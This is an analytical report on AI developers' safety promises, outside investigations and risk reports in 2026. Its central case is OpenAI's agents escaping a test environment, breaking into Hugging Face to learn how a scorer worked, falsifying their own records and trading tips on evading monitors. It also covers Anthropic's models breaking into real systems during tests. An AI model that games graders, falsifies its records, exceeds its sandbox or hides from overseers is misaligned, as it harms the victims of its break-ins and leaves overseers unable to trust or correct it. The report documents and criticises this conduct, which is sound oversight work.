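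One undated promise from September, that the companies' models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", may be easier to test than most of the dated ones. A single break-in could show that a company had failed, and the victim might report it even if the company didn't. But Mascellino writes that companies should "ensure" this, while The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they would "work to ensure" it. Under the second wording, a company whose model had broken into a hospital's computers could still say that it had been working to prevent break-ins.

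### What makes a promise testable

Each of these weak promises lets a company fall short without admitting it. A promise needs to name an act, because a company can point to almost anything to show that it "empowers" its trust and safety team, as the 2023 commitments required. It needs a date, or a company that hasn't acted can say that it soon will. It needs a threshold that someone else could apply, because a company that promises to keep a risk "acceptable" can call any result acceptable. It needs to say where the evidence will appear, or the company can claim to have done the work in private. And it needs a binding rule for making changes, or the company can rewrite the promise just before breaking it.

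These requirements overlap with the recommendations of Wang and colleagues, who want companies to specify a goal in each commitment, state what evidence would show that they had met it, and let the public verify it. Anthropic's experience with the pause shows why commitments also need a rule for changes.

A testable version of the accord's promise about auditors might read:

"By 31 January 2027 we will publish on our website the name of our auditor, the models it will examine and the terms on which it can publish. By 30 June we will publish its findings and mark every redaction. If a control fails in more than 1% of the auditor's trials, we will report that it does not work. We will announce any change to this promise 60 days in advance, explain it and keep the old version online. No change will apply to a model the auditor has already begun to examine."

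An outsider could check most of this by looking online for what was published and when. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor on the 1% threshold, because the auditor could choose easy trials. A breach would be hard to deny, but it would carry no penalty unless a law such as California's SB 53 imposed one.

Companies have reasons to resist such precision. Tests improve, so a threshold set in January may be useless by June. A fixed date can also push an auditor to finish before the work is done. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain, and Wang and colleagues see flexibility as an advantage of voluntary measures. A rule for changing promises addresses much of this, because the company can still adapt if it does so in public and before the promise becomes inconvenient. Precision could still lead companies to promise less,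 for example by replacing a vague promise to prevent catastrophes with an exact promise to publish a blog post, which outsiders could check but would have less reason to care about.

The roadmap promise in the accord is the easiest of the December promises to test, but a company can keep it by announcing a weak plan with distant dates. Readers who want to judge the plan should look for the thresholds in it and save a copy.

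## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, before and after outside investigation

Two months before the accord committed six companies to hiring outside auditors, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records of a serious safety failure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI described the incident several times over the next five weeks, and its account changed considerably.

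### Five weeks of changing accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Executives at other AI companies demanded details, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. The same day, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

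| Date | Source | Main points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first notice | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test |
| 28 July | OpenAI's first update | The second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; models also used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI's second update | METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their terms and findings |
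| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Staff saw warning signs in May and June; OpenAI connected its models to the attack only on 20 July |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack; some falsified parts of their own records |

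The apparent number of attackers changed the most. An agent is a copy of a model working on its own task, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. In under a week, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's first notice named two models but gave no number of agents, so a reader could easily have imagined one or two attackers. Even Cotra began the investigation assuming that "a few different agents" had got loose (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

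The outside investigation also changed the apparent motive for the attack. OpenAI first wrote that the models were after the test's answers. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had got by cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries an agent had falsified, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. In its first notice, OpenAI disclosed that the models had cheated but not that they had tried to hide it.

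### What OpenAI did not know, and what it had not said

Some of these changes came from new findings. OpenAI was still investigating when the outsiders arrived, and Cotra says they found the falsified records only on their second-to-last day. Corrections are also normal after a break-in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists several that Hugging Face, the victim, made to its own account in July.

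OpenAI was also slow to learn that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led it to investigate its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts from the Black Hat talk that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

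OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, but Hugging Face had by then found the address of an OpenAI system in its own evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its involvement to stay hidden. If 95% of candid companies and 80% of evasive ones would admit responsibility in that situation, the admission favors candor by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

People inside the company already knew other facts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that on 27 June security staff traced an alert to a run of the same hacking test, in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the run need not be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal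 system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and its significance. So "OpenAI knew" could mean that one team had seen signs of the board, or that the people who wrote the public notice had. It is harder to establish that the people who wrote the notice knew, but the technical report contains a strong hint that they did. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for their messages, yet OpenAI did not mention the messages in the notice it published the next day. Perhaps the responders had not told the people who wrote the notice, or the company wanted to understand the messages before describing them. Security would be a poor reason for the omission, because admitting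 that the agents had communicated would not have helped an attacker.

The first notice also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI left out the date, which would have shown readers that the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's August report left out the prompt it had given the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat.

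A separate episode is harder to explain by OpenAI having learned the facts late. In early September, researchers reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site. In a letter demanding answers from OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites the researchers' suggestion that the company knew about the wiki by June.

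Satter and Seetharaman then reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites and that the company "kept it quiet for months". They say the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) is more cautious about volunteers' growing list of sites. Most of those finds consist of a handful of posts, and nobody has traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

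On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. Posting on a wiki is less serious than breaking into a company, so the statement could be true even if OpenAI already knew about the wiki. But it would have given readers the wrong idea of how often OpenAI's agents had got round their restrictions.

### The investigators' terms

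The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening. OpenAI planned to have them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all. It limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

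They had seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question because an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which gave agents assigned to them more reason to cheat.

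The agreement excluded much of what an outsider would need to judge the company. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so their work provides no evidence for or against OpenAI's announcement on 18 August, covered by Fortune (2026), that it had paused some training for two weeks and was tightening security. They also did not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, even though METR had included both questions in its own proposal for investigating such incidents. Under that proposal, according to The Decoder, companies would log all such incidents and examine the most serious in depth. The investigators did not check OpenAI's technical report either. The 27 June alert is supported only by OpenAI's own account, though few companies would invent something so embarrassing.

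OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the terms they worked under. The investigators therefore put a redaction statement on the first page, telling readers that, apart from the marked cuts, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The marked cuts include some details of how OpenAI trained the main model. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. A redaction statement is far better than silent redaction, because someone who has seen the missing passages tells the reader how much they matter.

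The investigators could also test whether OpenAI had given them enough records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators took a random sample of posts from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 posts about the attack, they could identify who had written only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. With about 1,300 transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 posts and a probable author for six more. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

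This method is similar to capture-recapture in that it uses one set of records to measure the gaps in another. It would not catch a company determined to deceive, because OpenAI supplied both sets.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Some of the sharpest criticism appeared in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One commenter called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow, and objected that the investigators couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away. The commenter also disliked the investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, since other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators share some of that concern. They found that Sol often uncritically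 sided with the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Another commenter argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could cut text it disliked and could refuse to let investigators who displeased it examine the next incident. The commenter wanted an arrangement like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

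The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their main claims. The admission makes them more credible, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Money is a smaller worry, since METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models to do the work.

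Other commenters replied to the critics that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more data, and that the investigators' report was much better than having only the company's version. OpenAI was also not obliged to let anyone investigate. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do so. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

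The investigators' six-day stay supports both sides. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have missed the falsified records and most of the agents' activity, so OpenAI's original terms were inadequate, as the critics say. But when the investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not reach confident conclusions from the data they had, OpenAI offered more time and eventually more data. A reviewer willing to publish such a sentence has some leverage, even without legal powers, because the company would rather keep it out of the final version.

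OpenAI controlled the scope, so it could decide which questions the investigators answered, but the answers were unflattering. The investigators reported that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, that many had recognised it was outside their task, and that none had tried to alert a human. A company editing the report mainly for its image would have fought to remove those findings. Readers can rely fairly heavily on the report for what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it shows very little about how well OpenAI supervises its tests.

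### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI's first notice, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, and the earliest was in April. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

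Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left an internet connection open while the instructions told Claude there was none. It argued that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In one, though, the model correctly identified the target as real and continued. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations to notify them, and neither had noticed anything.

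Anthropic called its search "proactive" and contrasted it with OpenAI's experience. It found the incidents without a complaint from any victim and published them within a week. But it searched only after a competitor's disclosure, and the incidents had been in its records for up to three months.

Until then, Anthropic's record had looked clean. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's models have broken into someone's systems, and that the public would hear about only 5% of such break-ins if the developer never searched for them. A developer whose models had broken in would then still have a clean record 95% of the time. A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100/95 in favor of no break-in, and should raise the reader's estimate that none happened from 50% to only 51%. If the developer instead searches all its records with a method that catches 90% of break-ins,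 and publishes whatever it finds, a clean result has a ratio of 100/10 and should raise that estimate to 91%.

A spot check would not be enough. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that Anthropic made later, and points out that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A developer that never looks avoids the cost of a thorough search and has less to report, so ranking developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed would reward not looking. It would be fairer to ask each developer how many of its records it has searched, by what method, and how often that method finds incidents the developer has planted as a test.

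### Evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra (2026) published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity a month after the investigation. Many people in the industry were by then discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra thinks that discussion is premature. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

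If a reviewer nonetheless declares a company's risk acceptable, outsiders have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's. Cotra wants reviewers to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence means.

Cotra expects published evidence to help other developers, who need details to copy a safety method and find it hard, legally and socially, to exchange them in private. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have less to gain from fast development than company employees do. Published evidence also lets people judge the reviewers, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

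The Hugging Face investigation illustrates this last benefit. The LessWrong commenters could criticize the use of GPT-5.6 Sol only because the investigators had explained how they used it and where it went wrong. A one-line verdict that the models had "seriously misbehaved" would have given critics nothing to examine, and it would have been consistent with both OpenAI's first notice and the final report.

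Still, Cotra overstates a little in writing that a careful reader's interpretation of the report "is about as good as mine". The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, while readers have thirty verbatim extracts, some paraphrases and the investigators' charts. The investigators described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis.

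Brundage and colleagues put more weight on verification in their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing. They want outside auditors with deep access to private information to check developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against standards. The lowest of their four assurance levels covers time-limited audits of particular systems, while the highest requires continuous checks that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive its auditors.

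The two approaches can conflict, because a company may show more to an auditor who promises confidentiality. A confidential audit could work well if the company's claims were precise and the public had good reason to trust the auditor. Neither condition is generally met yet, which favours Cotra's approach for now. But assurance levels indicate how much the reviewers could see, and without knowing that, readers can easily misread published evidence.

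On this scale, the Hugging Face investigation belongs at the lowest level. It was short, it covered part of one incident, and the investigators depended on OpenAI to retrieve the records because they could not search its systems themselves. They went beyond that level by reading the agents' raw reasoning and measuring how complete the transcripts were. But they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and if OpenAI had wanted to hide something important, they might well have missed it.

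Even the lowest grade is too generous to the investigation in one respect, because an audit is supposed to test a company's claims and the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI had isolated its tests. OpenAI wrote in its first notice that it ran them in a "highly isolated environment", with network access only for installing software packages, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

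## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them in 2026

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reports concern harm that hasn't happened, whereas the Hugging Face investigators were reconstructing a past event. Anthropic published two of these reports in 2026, in February and August, and METR reviewed parts of both with access to nonpublic material.

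Readers without that access can still check whether a company's published results, if accurate, support its conclusions. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, did this for reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He published his findings in a post titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI, for instance, had reported that its o3 model matched or outperformed human experts on several biology tests. It still concluded that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold for biological risk, and didn't explain what score would have changed that conclusion.

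### A survey of 16 people

Five pages of Anthropic's February report cover the risk that AI will automate research and development, including research on AI itself. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

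METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. If 10% of a company's researchers thought a model could do a colleague's job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time, so a unanimous "no" could still miss a fair number of dissenters. A larger sample wouldn't help if most people misjudge what the model can do.

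METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In the example, leaving that person out raises the 19% to 21%, so the error hardly affects the result. The greater worry is that it suggests nobody had carefully checked the section, even though it was short and had one main piece of evidence. Any reader could have objected to the sample size, but finding the miscount required access to the raw answers.

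METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that this could be dangerous too.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed, but more evidence had appeared in the few months since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This later evidence can show that the decision to release the model turned out well, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for it, because the evidence wasn't available at the time.

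METR published two versions of its review, one of the section's original text and one that anticipated the revisions Anthropic evidently planned. METR advised readers to use the first version and listed the differences in an appendix. This is good practice because a criticism can look baseless once the company has fixed the passage it was about.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) offered more kinds of evidence on the same subject. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a new test in which a model has to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's most capable model, the unreleased Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can't see the problems or check the marking, but unlike after the survey, they know which number to look for in the next report.

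### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a much more serious mistake in the February report. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where people rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

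A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, no suspicious conversations reached the people who review them. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

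Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had typed in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That was an odd choice of what to read, given the footnote. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so an attacker working as one would have been hard to spot. Reading all 378 conversations would not have taken long, and if exactly one had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it.

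The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But after discovering the gap, the company thought it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and corrected its rating for that month from "very low" to "low".

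### An honest report can be wrong

Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February, so its staff probably believed it when they wrote "very low". An investigator who asked them whether they meant it would not have learned about the missing filter. An auditor who compared the report with the company's safety logs might also have missed it, because the same setting had kept the conversations out of those logs.

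The disclosure is good evidence of candour. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming, and counts the report as a moderately positive sign, provided the company isn't silently omitting the worst. When OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the victim was already close to identifying it. Anthropic seems to have been under no such pressure to disclose the missing classifiers.

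But the gap is also evidence that Anthropic can go a long time without noticing that a safeguard is off. Suppose a reader thought there was a 70% chance that Anthropic would report a serious fault it knew about, and an 80% chance that it would notice such a fault within a few months. The disclosure might raise the first figure to 90% and lower the second to 60%. The chance of the public hearing about a serious fault reasonably soon would then fall from 56% (0.7 × 0.8) to 54% (0.9 × 0.6). This reader should put more trust in what Anthropic says about its faults, but shouldn't be any more reassured when it reports none.

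Other discoveries that year give more reason to lower the second figure. In April, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which was exposed this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also didn't notice its models' break-ins during hacking tests until after OpenAI's disclosure.

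After reading the August report, Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic but was slightly less confident that its models were safe. Several of the arguments about misalignment seemed weak to him, and if they were the best the company could find, that was itself a reason for concern. A company has a strong incentive to publish its best argument, so readers who expected a better one should become less confident in the conclusion.

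The ratings are hard to test. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium", but thought any answer would be "kind of vibey" without strict definitions of the levels.

Readers who compare only the ratings can also miss a change in what the company is measuring. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, they might have met the old one. Anthropic disclosed the change near the front of the report, which is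 much better than making it quietly, but the statement that its models are below the threshold gives less assurance than it would have in February.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the increase.

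Anthropic describes this threshold as a possible early warning, not proof of danger. But Mowshowitz quotes a list of ambitious security and oversight projects that the company planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold, and judges that it was not close to finishing them all. A true figure of 2.1 instead of 1.9 would therefore have made little difference to the danger, but it would have meant that Anthropic should already have completed those projects.

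In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

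In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence agreed with the company's best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt about that estimate. Suppose the company's private beliefs formed a bell curve centred on 1.85, slightly under its estimate to allow for the suspected error, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It would then have seen about a 31% chance that the true figure was above 2. Few people who read "not yet" would guess that the company thought it was that likely to be wrong.

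Secrecy is a poor excuse for omitting the admission of doubt, because it gives a competitor nothing to copy. Anthropic also allowed the private wording to be published in November, although it had the right to redact METR's review. The omission was a mild case of selective disclosure, but it concerned the one point on the scale where the answer had consequences under Anthropic's own policy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra reports that in the same week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.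 Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

Outsiders could not have settled the matter from public figures. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to answer a similar question this way. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

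Even if Kwa was right, doubling what researchers get done does not double the pace of progress. In the simple model that Cotra uses, researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better methods, so doubling the work speeds up discovery only by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The other source of progress is the growing amount of computing power used for training. If the two sources had been contributing equally, models would improve about 1.2 times as fast as before. If researchers really were getting eight times as much done, which Kwa did not suggest, models would improve about 1.9 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore does not show whether the company's pace of progress had doubled.

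### A veto in October, redactions in November

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic followed different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic had pledged in the White House accord two weeks earlier to work with outside evaluators. But the review that METR published on 20 October still followed the old terms.

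Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did that work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do it before the announcement and describe it as relatively lightweight. The two documents of 5 November were the review of the speed-up claim and a longer study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

| Term | Review of 20 October | Documents of 5 November |
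| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | The internal version of the risk report | The internal report, other company data and about 15 interviews |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | METR's statements on redaction mention no such right |
| What Anthropic could cut | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What it did cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up |

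The review was published in full, while the study lost much of its evidence even though its terms were better. For the review, Jurkovic and colleagues had read only a document that Anthropic wrote, so they knew few secrets that Anthropic hadn't already decided how to handle. They made some changes after hearing from the company, mostly to wording, but none to their conclusions.

An uncut review doesn't show that a veto is harmless. Suppose reviewers reach a favourable verdict 90% of the time when a safety claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, with or without a veto, because the company wouldn't block it. But a veto can keep readers from seeing an unfavourable review, which would have a ratio of 10/60, or about 0.17, and would be stronger evidence.

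A favourable verdict is even weaker evidence if the company can commission several reviews without telling anyone. With three independent reviewers, at least one favourable verdict is nearly certain if the claim is true and 78% likely if it is false. If the company publishes only that one, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and METR's critical review of the February report became public. But a reader who learns that a company had a veto should also want to know how many reviews it commissioned.

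Anthropic's right to cut "any non-public information" is still very broad, since nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company is non-public. METR explains that it could disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether any of METR's findings depended on them, which was the real improvement for readers.

### The missing evidence

METR used that right in its longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times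 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

The main evidence that METR could publish was an index that combines many test scores. In the main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's preference for a figure around 2 relies partly on evidence it could not publish.

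AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers looking for the reason in METR's report would have found a notice near the top that Anthropic had let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but had redacted a majority of the supporting evidence METR considered most informative.

Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason but did not endorse it, Brinsa writes, and said readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

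METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR weighed it well as well as reported it honestly. They cannot test METR's judgement, a problem Cotra had warned about in September when arguing that reviewers should publish their evidence. Cotra also points out that the cuts include METR's reasons for crediting most of the present pace to AI. That leaves outsiders very little with which to check the second half of Anthropic's threshold, which concerns what is causing the speed-up.

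Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how it sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would add to the risk METR was assessing. Still, readers can learn something from METR's not endorsing these redactions, because it has endorsed Anthropic's redactions before. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found its redactions justified on balance.

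Anthropic also left the headline conclusion alone, which counts slightly in its favour. But the report came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The claim "improving twice as fast" can appeal to investors even though it may alarm regulators, so it was not necessarily bad news for Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. In its November notice, METR addressed three of these criteria, telling readers that the redactions were extensive, that they affected evidence important to the conclusions, and that Anthropic had given a reason for them. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

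Readers know less about whether the hidden evidence supports the same conclusion as the published evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it does, and that the full case is stronger than the public one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

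In August, Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment left out or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that after 24 minutes the model responded that the section was candid and largely faithful, but that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents when a more abstract description was possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident secret. Although a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, its objection is useful because readers would not otherwise have known how much that cut mattered.

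### What to ask about any review

These cases suggest asking who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer saw, who could block the review or cut parts of it, and whether the reviewer was free to disclose the cuts.

Anthropic itself invited METR to review its risk reports, and it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should request one next time. A reviewer picked by the trust would be less beholden to the managers whose work it was reviewing.

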